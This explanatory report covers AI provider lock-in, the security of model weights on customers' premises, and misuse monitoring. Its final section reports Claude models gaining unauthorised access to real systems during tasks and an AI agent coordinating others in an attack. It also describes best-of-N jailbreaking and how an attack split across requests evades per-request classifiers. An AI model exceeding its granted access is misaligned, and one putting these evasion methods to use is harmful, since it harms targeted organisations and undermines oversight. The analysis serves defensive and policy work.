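AI prices show some signs of this pattern. After 30 November 2026, Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens. But this was an ordinary introductory offer, since Google had announced the end date at launch and new customers pay the higher price too.

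The pricing of older models on Amazon Bedrock fits the theory better. Models that launched there before September 2026 can enter a period of "public extended access" in their last months, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. The model's provider sets the price during this period, and AWS tells customers to expect an increase. New customers can't use the model by then, so only existing customers who haven't moved yet pay the higher price. Part of the increase may reflect the cost of keeping an old model running for a few users.

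### The cost of staying

The example assumed that staying with its provider would cost the company nothing. With AI models, this is rarely true for long. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. Customers who still use it will have to move to another model, even if they stay with OpenAI.

The customer is therefore choosing between two moves, and what holds it back from the rival is only the difference in their cost:

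extra cost of leaving = cost of moving to the rival − cost of moving to the provider's successor model

Suppose the company in the example would spend $45,000 on prompts and tests for the successor and another $40,000 on retraining. Staying would then cost $85,000 and leaving $100,000, a difference of $15,000 that the lower price would cover in six or seven weeks. With the exit charge for the hardware included, the extra cost of leaving falls to $215,000, which the company would recover in a little over two years instead of more than three.

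Economists usually leave out the cost of switching between products from the same firm. Farrell and Klemperer mention in a footnote that customers faced switching costs between different IBM computers until IBM introduced the compatible System/360 family, but they analyze only moves between firms. For AI models, the cost of switching within a firm matters a good deal because customers have to move to a new model every year or two.

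A provider that makes it easy to upgrade to its newer models helps its customers and also makes them less likely to leave. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon accepts the same kinds of request as Gemini 4 Argon, the model it replaces, so a developer can move to it with few code changes. Moving to Claude would take more work.

### How much notice providers give

Short notice can undo the benefit of this choice, because a customer with two weeks to move will probably take the replacement that needs the least work, which is normally the provider's own.

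OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as versions for coding. It may give as little as two weeks for previews. It has sometimes given more notice than promised, such as three months for a preview model that operates a computer.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, and the company gives little more than that. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it switched the model off on 30 November. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. It has committed to keeping the weights of old models and hopes to offer those models publicly again, but this doesn't help a customer that needs a retired model within the next month.

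The host can greatly affect how long a model stays available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 will remain on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, more than four months after Anthropic retired it, although the price may go up in January. For models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's own terms.

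Even AWS's longer period isn't fully reliable. AWS promised six months for older models, but in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore it moved Claude 3 Haiku to legacy status on 10 October 2026 and set its final date for 13 November, 34 days later. Customers there had some warning, since AWS had begun retiring the same model in most other regions in March.

Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and doesn't grant extensions. It also emails customers at least 60 days before that date. This is the easiest policy to plan around, but Microsoft usually names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before the old model retires. Customers with reserved capacity may get only about 30 days to test the replacement on that capacity.

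Google has been the fastest to replace its models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it announced in its release notes that the model was deprecated and that requests for it were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 1 December it told users of Gemini 4 Argon, then seven weeks old, that their requests would go to Carbon in two weeks. Google had written in September that it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". It gave notice for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and began rerouting requests on 1 December.

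Google Cloud keeps a separate retirement schedule for the same models. As of May 2026, it announced a model's retirement date once the next stable version was out and blocked new tuning one month before retirement. A company that uses Gemini should therefore check which of Google's two platforms its contract covers.

| Provider | Promised minimum notice | Recent example | What happens at the end |
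|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | GPT-5: six months | The model becomes unavailable |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days | Requests fail |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Six months or 45 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: six months | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | 60 days, with the date set at launch | Two versions of GPT-4o, replaced by GPT-5.1 | Most standard deployments switch automatically |
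| Google (Gemini API) | None stated in the release notes | Gemini 4 Argon: two weeks | Google sends requests to a newer model |

Automatic replacement keeps a product running, but the product's developer may never have tested the new model. For a chatbot that recommends films, this is probably better than an outage, but a hospital that has checked how one model summarises medical notes might prefer the requests to fail. Microsoft lets customers turn off automatic upgrades.

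### Whether fine-tuning ties a developer to its provider

Fine-tuning could tie a developer to its provider because the tuned model can't be moved elsewhere. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* compares a tuned model to a private copy of somebody else's software that its owner has to update whenever the original changes. When the provider retires the base model, the developer can train again on a new one, give up tuning, or put off the decision until the old model stops working.

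But a developer can take its training data anywhere. An insurer that tuned GPT-4.1 on thousands of letters and claim codes can convert the same file and upload it to Google. It can also take the letters it set aside for testing, the notes its staff made on difficult cases and any scoring program it wrote in Python. Collecting and checking this material is often the expensive part of the work, while the training job may take only hours. The insurer would have serious difficulty moving only if it hadn't kept the file. The blog post describes failing to keep it as distressingly common but gives no figures.

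In the illustrative example, the tuned model adds $40,000 to the cost of leaving while the base model is in service. Once the provider retires the base model, the company has to pay for retraining whether it stays or leaves, so the tuned model no longer gives it a reason to stay.

A customer that depends on tuning has a reason to leave if the provider doesn't allow tuning of the successor model. OpenAI's customers are now in this position, since its self-serve platform never offered tuning for GPT-5 or later models. So are any companies that tuned Claude 3 Haiku. AWS had offered that tuning in its Oregon region but removed the model there on 10 September 2026.

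OpenAI's customers can also retrain their models at Microsoft, which will run tuned GPT-4.1 models until 14 October 2027 and tuned GPT-4o models until 1 October 2027. The GPT-4o date is later than the March date Microsoft announced in February. A customer that moves to Microsoft changes hosts but still depends on OpenAI's models.

The opposite claim is that developers depend more on a provider when they can't tune its models. To get the behaviour they want, they have to use long prompts, many examples and the provider's own tools, all fitted to one model. They also can't teach a small, cheap model to do the job, so they need one that is good enough without further training, and only a few companies make the best of those.

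This is partly true, but prompts are plain text that the customer can keep. A developer can try them on a rival's model the same day, though getting reliable results may take weeks. In the example, leaving would cost a company $100,000 with a tuned model and $60,000 without one. The company without a tuned model would be more locked in only if its extra work on prompts and tools cost over $40,000 to redo. That seems increasingly unlikely for ordinary tasks, as models have become better at following instructions.

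A tuned model also locks a company in less as its advantage over newer base models shrinks. The blog post describes a hypothetical tuned model that was 15 percentage points more accurate than last year's base model but is only three points better than this year's. A company that measures this difference on its own work may find that it can drop the tuned model and choose any provider.

Fine-tuning probably increases lock-in a little for most developers, mainly between one model retirement and the next. The lack of fine-tuning mostly harms developers whose work needs it, because they have fewer suppliers to choose from and so find it harder to leave any one of them. Their main options are Google, Amazon and open-weight models.

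### What self-hosting does to the cost of leaving

A company that runs a closed model in its own building already has its documents and records there, so it can try another model without first exporting years of files from a cloud.

The company may still depend on its supplier for almost everything else. In an AWS AI Factory, AWS controls the machines and the updates. A customer can hold encryption keys, but they protect only the customer's own data. AWS's published retirement dates refer to its regions, so a buyer should have the dates for its own site written into the contract.

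Teams in an AI Factory use the same interfaces as in AWS's cloud, so, as Cornelißen points out, a company already on AWS has to change very little in its applications. It could therefore also go back to AWS's cloud fairly cheaply. It could also replace Claude with another model that AWS offers there. Leaving AWS would be much more expensive, because the company would lose the machines too and have to find others before its software could run again.

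Leaving costs less with Google's connected version of Gemini, because the customer owns the servers. If the $200,000 in the example were the price of those servers, and the company could still get $150,000 of use from them by running an open-weight model, only $50,000 would count as a cost of leaving. Adding the $100,000 for prompts, tests and retraining would bring the total to $150,000, which the savings would cover during the second year. Lock-in therefore depends more on who owns the hardware and what else it can run than on where it is located.

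An organisation whose data may not leave the building also has fewer suppliers to switch to. For a leading closed model, it can choose between AWS and Google. It can also run an open-weight model, which is the only option that lets it change hosts without changing models. Bedrock will drop Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 30 March 2027, for example, but customers can run the same weights with another host or on their own servers. Their prompts will still suit the model, and most of their test results will still hold. If they tuned the model through a service that lets them export the adapter, they can move the adapter too.

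### How often companies switch or use several models

VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether they had replaced the model in a working product in the previous year. In its October 2026 survey, 47% said yes, as reported by Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*. Among these companies:

- 13% needed almost no work beyond changing a setting
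- 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering
- 36% needed more than a month

The last group is part of the 70%. Some companies had to rework the application or go back to the old model.

These figures count any change of model, including an upgrade from the same provider. Many of the changes were probably upgrades, since Menlo Ventures found in 2025 that far more teams upgraded with their existing provider than switched to another. If so, the survey supports the point that staying costs money too. It may also understate the cost of switching, because companies that expected a very difficult move had a reason not to try. Google's two weeks looks very short compared with the survey's results.

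The share of enterprises that run three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%, according to a chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026). A company that has contracts with three providers has done the legal checks and learned how their models behave, so it can move work between them more cheaply. But if it uses each model for a different task, such as Claude for coding and Gemini for reading documents, it may find either one just as hard to replace.

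About 70% of executives in an IBM survey said that changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, according to クラウド Watch's *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (2026). IBM sells AI products and gains when customers worry about depending on its rivals, but VentureBeat's figures suggest that the executives' view has some basis.

Consumers behave quite differently. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, describes a study of American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI by the economists Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao. They found that people who pay for AI often cancel or switch. The theory would predict this, because someone who subscribes to a chat application has little to rebuild. The finding provides little evidence about how a bank with a hundred applications would behave.

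### Whether the law makes leaving easier

The EU Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch. It defines these as services that give customers on-demand network access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. The definition doesn't mention AI models, but a model offered through an API seems to fit it, since customers share the provider's chips and use as much capacity as they need. A provider could argue that it sells answers rather than computing resources, but sellers of other online software, whom the Act is meant to cover, could say much the same.

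If the Act applies, a provider can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. The provider must then help with the move, normally within 30 days, and let the customer export its data. Until 12 January 2027, the provider can charge only what the switch costs it. From that date, it may not charge for the switch.

These rules would help a developer get back its prompts, training files and stored answers, but probably not a tuned model. The data that a customer can export excludes the provider's trade secrets, and the weights of a closed model are a clear example of these. A customer might argue that it owns an adapter trained on its own examples, but it couldn't use the adapter without the base model. The Act also doesn't require a provider to keep an old model running.

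The ban on switching charges doesn't cover early termination penalties, so the $200,000 exit charge in the example could still be allowed. It's also less certain that the Act covers an AI Factory, because machines reserved for one customer don't fit the definition's "shared pool" well. Software that a customer licenses and runs on its own servers seems to fit the definition even less. The Act therefore helps customers that use a model through the cloud most, and they have the least hardware to worry about.

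In the United States, federal guidance on lock-in applies to government purchases. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, told them in memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI to avoid costly dependence on one vendor and to seek contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer, and clear pricing. The memorandum covers model services that an agency buys as AI, but not AI features inside common commercial products, and it gives private companies no rights.

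The memorandum goes further than the Data Act by calling for portable models as well as data. An agency could ask for a copy of a model tuned on its records. A vendor of open-weight models could easily agree. OpenAI or Anthropic would probably refuse to hand over weights, but might offer the training data and test results instead. The agency would then have to decide whether the better, closed model was worth depending on its vendor.

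Federal agencies have had this problem before. In a 1993 study cited by Farrell and Klemperer, the economist Shane Greenstein found that agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after he allowed for other reasons that vendor might have suited them. He thought switching costs were an important part of the explanation.

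## Keeping weights secret on a customer's premises

A provider that won't share its weights with a customer may still have to put them in the customer's building, because a model can only run where its weights are. If someone steals them, the provider can't get them back. RAND pointed out that a developer can lose its weights through one less secure copy, even if it protects the others well.

Every new site therefore adds some risk. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of succeeding at any one site, and that what happens at one site doesn't affect the others. The chance that at least one of n sites loses the weights in a year is:

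1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If each site independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 sites. The 1% is invented, and the risk differs between real sites. If the provider's own data centres are much safer than its customers' buildings, nearly all of the risk comes from the customers' sites. A flaw in software that every site uses could also expose all the copies at once.

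### How long a copy takes to leave

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, but a trillion weights is a reasonable round number. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send them over a network is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 10 gigabits a second, the weights leave in about 13 minutes.
- At 1 megabit a second, they take about 93 days.

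Connections inside a data centre can be much faster than either. AWS's newest networking card, Nitro v7, supports up to 1.6 terabits a second (Haranas 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*), enough to move a terabyte in five seconds.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models still work fairly well with their weights rounded to four bits, which halves the size. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token, and a quarter of them might be useful to a thief. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full file. For the example model, that would be 100 gigabytes, which would take 80 seconds to copy out over the fast connection and about nine days over the slow one.

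### What limits on outgoing traffic can do

A slow connection gives a security team time to notice a theft. For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND gives the example of a server that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take about 285 years. To stop capable state-backed attackers, RAND suggests using hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to limit all outgoing traffic to around 5% of the weights' size per year, so that a full copy would take about 20 years.

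The model's answers are outgoing traffic too, so the limit also restricts legitimate use. For the example model, 5% is 50 gigabytes a year. At about four bytes per token of English text, this allows about 400 tokens a second, or eight simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. That would be enough for a small office but not for a bank running AI agents. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and hindered legitimate users little, while others thought they seriously harmed legitimate use and didn't work.

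On-premises deployment makes the weights easier to keep secret in one respect. The model's answers stay in the building, so the outside connection can have low bandwidth. The provider mostly needs it for incoming updates and for short messages confirming that the machine is in order. A low-bandwidth connection suits a single server better than an AI Factory, which AWS links to its cloud over a high-bandwidth network.

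However, limits on network traffic don't stop a person from carrying out a disk. The server that Google certifies for on-premises Gemini has six 15.36-terabyte drives for the software that runs the model, and any one of them could hold the example model 15 times over. The provider therefore has to make a stolen copy useless, which it can do by encrypting the weights on the disk. But the chips can't compute with encrypted weights, so the machine has to decrypt them to answer a question, and a thief who controls the machine may be able to read them then.

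### How a sealed deployment works

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor and AI chips set aside a protected area where they can use data that the machine's operator can't read. Anthropic says such a system can protect the customer's prompts and answers, or the model itself, including its architecture. Both matter when, for example, a bank runs Gemini on its own premises, because the bank doesn't want Google to read its prompts and Google doesn't want the bank to read the model's weights.

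Google Cloud documents much of the process for Gemini on the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud. It doesn't explain how the decryption key reaches the machine, so the second and fourth steps below follow the general design in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*.

1. **The customer installs a certified machine.** For Gemini, this is a Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 chips. The customer gives Google the machine's identification details, and a Google technician visits to install the software.
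2. **The provider delivers encrypted weights.** The customer can hold the files but can't use them.
3. **The machine proves what it is running.** The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it. Changing the software would change the fingerprint. This is attestation, and it has to cover the AI chips as well as the main processor. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both together for some Nvidia chips.
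4. **A key service releases the decryption key.** The service compares the evidence with the provider's list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key into the protected area. The people who run the server never receive it.
5. **The software decrypts the weights in protected memory.** They are readable there and nowhere else.
6. **The customer uses a local address.** Its programs can send prompts there but can't request the weights.

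Google keeps checking the machine after the model has started, so the machine needs a constant internet connection. If Google loses contact with it for more than 30 minutes in a row, the protected virtual machines shut down until contact resumes. Someone who unplugged the server and took it home would therefore be unable to run Gemini on it. A hospital that had installed the model partly to keep its work inside the building would also lose the use of it during a long internet outage.

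An air-gapped site can't have this kind of contact with Google. The provider has to rely on the hardware and on whoever guards the room, and it may learn of tampering only when somebody visits.

NVIDIA's design spreads trust among several parties. The customer controls what data goes in and where the answers go, but not the weights or keys. The platform operator is trusted to keep the service running and could turn it off, but shouldn't be able to read the model. Whoever runs the key service has to be honest and competent, because an intruder who took it over could approve the wrong software and send it the key.

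Bugs inside the protected area are another weakness, since the software there has to read the weights to work. A flaw might let an attacker extract them through the local address employees use to send the model questions. RAND therefore wants that software to be simple, audited and unable to output anything except the model's answers.

### What outsiders have checked

According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, confidential virtual machines and Intel's attestation protect both weights and prompts while they are in use. Google's product pages explain the design but don't cite an outside test of it.

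NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Private AI Compute, a similar but separate Google service, using documentation and pointers to code that Google supplied. The consultants reported some findings and said that their coverage of several components was limited. The review is a good sign that Google is willing to have such systems examined, but it doesn't show that a Dell server in a customer's building is secure.

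AWS's case rests on Nitro, the hardware and software that underlie its servers. Amazon says that Nitro v7 provides "Zero Operator Access" for both its own Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips, and that Bedrock does the same during inference. AWS introduced v7 on 1 December 2026, the day before it announced Claude in AI Factories, and its chief executive spoke mostly about the card's speed. Nobody appears to have published an outside test of v7 by early December, when the product was a few days old.

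In late 2022, AWS hired an outside firm, NCC Group, to review the architecture of an earlier version of Nitro, with a focus on specific security claims (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists the claims that NCC Group upheld, including that AWS employees cannot log in to the underlying server, that no administrative tool can reach customers' content there, and that the server runs only tested and signed software.

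This design review was useful but narrow. It assessed whether the system would meet its claims if built as described, not whether a skilled team could break into a real machine. The claims were also about AWS staff's access to customers' data. In an AI Factory, Anthropic also needs to protect its weights from people at the customer's site.

AWS has since gone further on the software side by introducing the Nitro Isolation Engine in 2026, which keeps virtual machines on the same server apart. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, reports that it is backed by 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof, including proof that information can't flow between virtual machines without authorisation. For the code it covers, this is much stronger evidence than testing. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. But a proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves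 as specified, and someone with tools and a few hours of undisturbed physical access may be able to change how the hardware behaves.

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence beyond the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machines protect Gemini's weights on the customer's server | Google Cloud | The product's documentation cites none |
| AWS staff can't log in to Nitro servers | AWS | NCC Group's design review of an earlier version |
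| Nitro keeps virtual machines apart | AWS | A machine-checked proof, which AWS plans to open to outsiders |
| Nitro v7 extends protection from operators to AI chips | Amazon | Apparently none published by early December 2026 |

### RAND's security levels and what providers claim

RAND's study defines five security levels that can be used to specify how much security is enough. Each level is named for the strongest attacker that the system should be able to stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The study draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

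| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of weights, even by authorised staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing traffic |
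| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed on the lower levels but much less on the top two. Some believed SL3's measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major power.

Confidential computing was one of the few measures the experts overwhelmingly supported, but RAND attached three conditions to it. The protected area must resist physical attack, the key must exist only inside it, and only audited, signed code may run there. In 2024, AI chips with confidential computing did not meet the first condition. NVIDIA's threat model still excludes physical attack, so buying such chips doesn't bring a site up to SL4.

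Google places itself fairly low on this scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets out its current protocols for severe risks from its models. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. This standard falls somewhere between SL2 and SL3. The article criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

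Anthropic uses its own scale, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.3 in May 2026. Version 3 keeps the existing "ASL-3" protections and requires them to cover insiders, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy also recommends SL4, but as a standard for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that some costly measures make sense only if its competitors adopt them too, since it might otherwise fall behind. Thezvi objects that if safety requires SL4, a company with weaker protections is by its own account not doing enough.

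These are company-wide standards, and a customer's site could fall short of them. If one customer keeps a copy of the weights in a room that a cleaner can open, the weights aren't protected to SL3, even if the developer's own offices are.

### What physical attacks have shown

Three academic studies published in autumn 2025 showed that someone with physical access can defeat confidential computing on widely used servers. Battering RAM and WireTap covered machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which came mainly from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, covered current Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory. The equipment cost under $1,000.

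TEE.fail extracted the secret keys that the hardware uses for attestation. Anyone with such a key can make an insecure machine look secure, and the paper showed that this also undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. This is about the worst way for a sealed deployment to fail, because the key service sends the decryption key for the weights to any machine whose evidence it accepts.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes such attacks. Google Cloud makes a broader claim, that secure enclaves (the protected areas) are designed so that even people with physical access can't learn what is in their memory, and it gives Intel's SGX as an example. After TEE.fail, a provider should plan around the chip makers' narrower description.

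Google's certified server has Intel processors, DDR5 memory and attestation based on SGX, so it is the type of machine that TEE.fail covers. The researchers didn't attack Gemini, and Google may have further safeguards. For example, it knows the identity of every server it has approved and could refuse to send keys to any other. Wilson lists protection against physical attacks as a function of AWS's Nitro security chip, but the claims NCC Group upheld are about staff access and administrative tools.

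It is reasonable for a chip's protections to exclude physical attacks when the chip is in a cloud company's data centre. The company has guards, cameras and locked doors, and the customers whose data it holds are elsewhere. On a customer's premises, the customer has physical access to the chip, so the exclusion leaves the model's provider without the protection it needs most.

### When the customer owns the building

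RAND's rules for physical security assume that the developer, or somebody it trusts, controls who can reach the machines. At SL3, anyone who reaches them must pass at least two locked or guarded points, and the developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, must run the guarding. At SL4, one or two people can't reach the machines without further approval, nobody may bring a phone, and third parties never get access.

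Hosting weights in a customer's data centre inherently breaks several of these rules. In the Google arrangement, the customer maintains the server, so its technicians have legitimate reasons to open the case. Google therefore relies almost entirely on encryption, attestation and its half-hour limit on lost contact. AWS is better placed, because only its own staff may operate an AI Factory and it assesses the data centre against its standards. But the guards still work for the customer, and the building may belong to a landlord.

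Most customers have little reason to steal a model. A bank would risk its contract, its reputation and a lawsuit to obtain something it already uses, and open-weight models only a few months behind are free. A more likely thief is a bribed technician, or a foreign intelligence service that finds the bank easier to break into than AWS. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. A contract with Anthropic wouldn't stop a government from ordering the guards to open the room.

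A physical attack requires undisturbed time with a machine. A provider could make that time harder to get by insisting on a locked cage with cameras that its own staff watch, requiring two people for every repair, and inspecting the machines without notice. These measures cost money, but they are ordinary. Some government sites may already be better guarded than the provider's own.

The provider can also choose which model to send. Google's documentation for the H200 server lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and ageing model that would give a thief little advantage over a free open-weight model. AWS offers the much stronger Claude Opus in AI Factories, but AWS and Anthropic restrict Fable to selected countries. A seller worried about theft would restrict the model it least wanted stolen, though AWS and Anthropic may have other reasons.

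The software that runs a model efficiently is also secret, because it reflects methods that rivals would like to learn. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Encryption can hide this software along with the weights, but it can't protect what a visiting engineer knows about how the system works.

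### Distillation needs no weights

A rival can also obtain part of a model's value by distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers. The rival sends a large number of prompts and uses the answers as training examples, much as a customer does in supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model imitates the original on the kinds of task the prompts covered but isn't a copy of it, and the rival needs a decent model of its own to start from. The rival can do all this through an ordinary account, without access to the servers that hold the weights.

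Developers say this already happens on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be roughly 64 gigabytes of text, a small fraction of the example model's size. A limit on outgoing traffic that made copying the weights take 20 years would still let out 50 gigabytes of answers a year.

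To defend against distillation, RAND recommends limiting how much each account can ask, and detecting and blocking suspicious patterns across many accounts. A provider can do this on its own service, but not on a customer's premises if the prompts never leave the building. A dishonest customer could save every answer its machine produced.

Even so, on-premises customers are probably a minor source of this risk. The provider knows who they are and has a contract with them, and a fixed set of machines can produce only a limited number of answers. Anyone planning to distil Claude would find it easier to open false accounts on the public service than to host an AI Factory and wait months for delivery.

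For a provider worried mainly about competition, distillation is a larger threat than weight theft. A rival can do it cheaply from another country and repeat it with each new model, whereas stealing weights yields only one version. Refusing to sell on-premises access would do almost nothing to prevent distillation.

Stealing a model's weights is worse than distilling it when the danger lies in what the model can do. Someone who distils a model through a provider's interface gets only the answers that the provider's safeguards allow, while a thief with the weights gets every ability the model has, including those it was trained not to use. Keeping a small model like Gemini 2.5 Flash on a sealed server in a bank seems an acceptable risk. If the model could find serious security flaws on its own, the provider would need much better protection against physical attack than chip makers now promise,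 or would need to keep the server in a building guarded by its own staff.

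## Detecting and stopping misuse the provider cannot see

Encryption can stop a thief from copying a model, but it doesn't stop an employee from asking the model to help break into another company. When a provider runs a model on its own machines, it has three powers it can use against misuse:

- It can see prompts and answers and look for signs of harm.
- It can correct the model, or the filters around it, for every user at once.
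- It can cut off a user, a customer or everyone.

Amazon Bedrock customers experienced all three in the summer of 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required hosts to keep its users' prompts and answers for 30 days. Three days later, Anthropic had AWS withdraw the model from all users to comply with a US export-control directive, according to InfoQ (2026). AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* announced that Fable 5 had returned with stronger guardrails against misuse.

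Stopping misuse partly depends on detecting it. A provider can't cut off a particular wrongdoer without noticing the wrongdoing. But once it learns of a flaw from one customer, it can fix that flaw for all the others, including those whose prompts it never sees.

### Why checking one request at a time misses some attacks

The simplest safeguard is a classifier, an AI system trained to recognise misuse, which checks each request and answer separately. The host can delete the text afterwards, so this works with zero data retention. But an attacker can spread the work over several requests that all look harmless.

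Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of possible misuse that spans conversations in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Engineers have good reasons to ask both kinds of question, but together they may point to an attack.

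Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much the combination helps:

odds of an attacker = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The prior odds reflect how common attackers are among all users. Each r is how many times more common a certain kind of request is among attackers than among other users. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each suspicious request is ten times as common among attackers. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 0.1%, too low to justify blocking them. After four, it is about 50%, but a system that keeps no record of earlier requests would still put it at 0.1%.

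The formula unrealistically assumes that an ordinary user's requests are independent of one another. A bank's security tester might ask all four questions in an afternoon. The real odds therefore rise more slowly than the formula implies, and someone who knows what the tester does may have to review the case.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 works is about 92%. This example is a weaker argument for storing text, because a host could probably catch crude versions by counting an account's blocked requests.

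According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Anthropic also reports that criminals have used credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to spot without a record of how the account is normally used.

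An agent can cause harm that nobody intended. While working on a legitimate task, it may exploit a software flaw to get into a database that its user never meant it to open. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A long task can go wrong gradually, so a monitor that checks only one step may miss the problem.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that want to monitor their customers, though they also had a commercial reason not to ask for monitoring. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. This makes it more believable that Anthropic considered the rule necessary for safety.

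### From 30-day retention to records in the customer's cloud

Anthropic's June rule applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has more safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. The company calls both "covered models" and planned to apply the rule to later models with similar abilities.

The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that used Claude through AWS, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Anthropic promised that its employees would read a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read these conversations, with tools that prevented copying and a log they couldn't alter. Anthropic would delete the text after 30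 days, except for material needed for a safety investigation or required by law.

Bedrock customers had to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share", which let AWS keep their text and share it with Anthropic. But Anthropic's early help page said the data would stay in their AWS environment. Customers who had chosen Bedrock to keep their data from model providers had good reason to be confused and annoyed.

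InfoQ pointed out that the change would also make Anthropic a sub-processor, meaning another company that handles the customer's data. A regulated customer would then have to amend contracts and update its records of who processes what. InfoQ distinguished this role from the fear that Anthropic would train future models on the data, which the rule did not allow.

Forrester worried in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that safety monitoring had moved closer to possible government visibility, because the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release. The match is weak evidence of a link, since the order's framework was voluntary and concerned models rather than customers' conversations.

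On 19 August, OpenAI sided with customers by keeping zero data retention for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without letting its staff read the requests. According to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026), Reuters reported the next day that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the required records in their own cloud.

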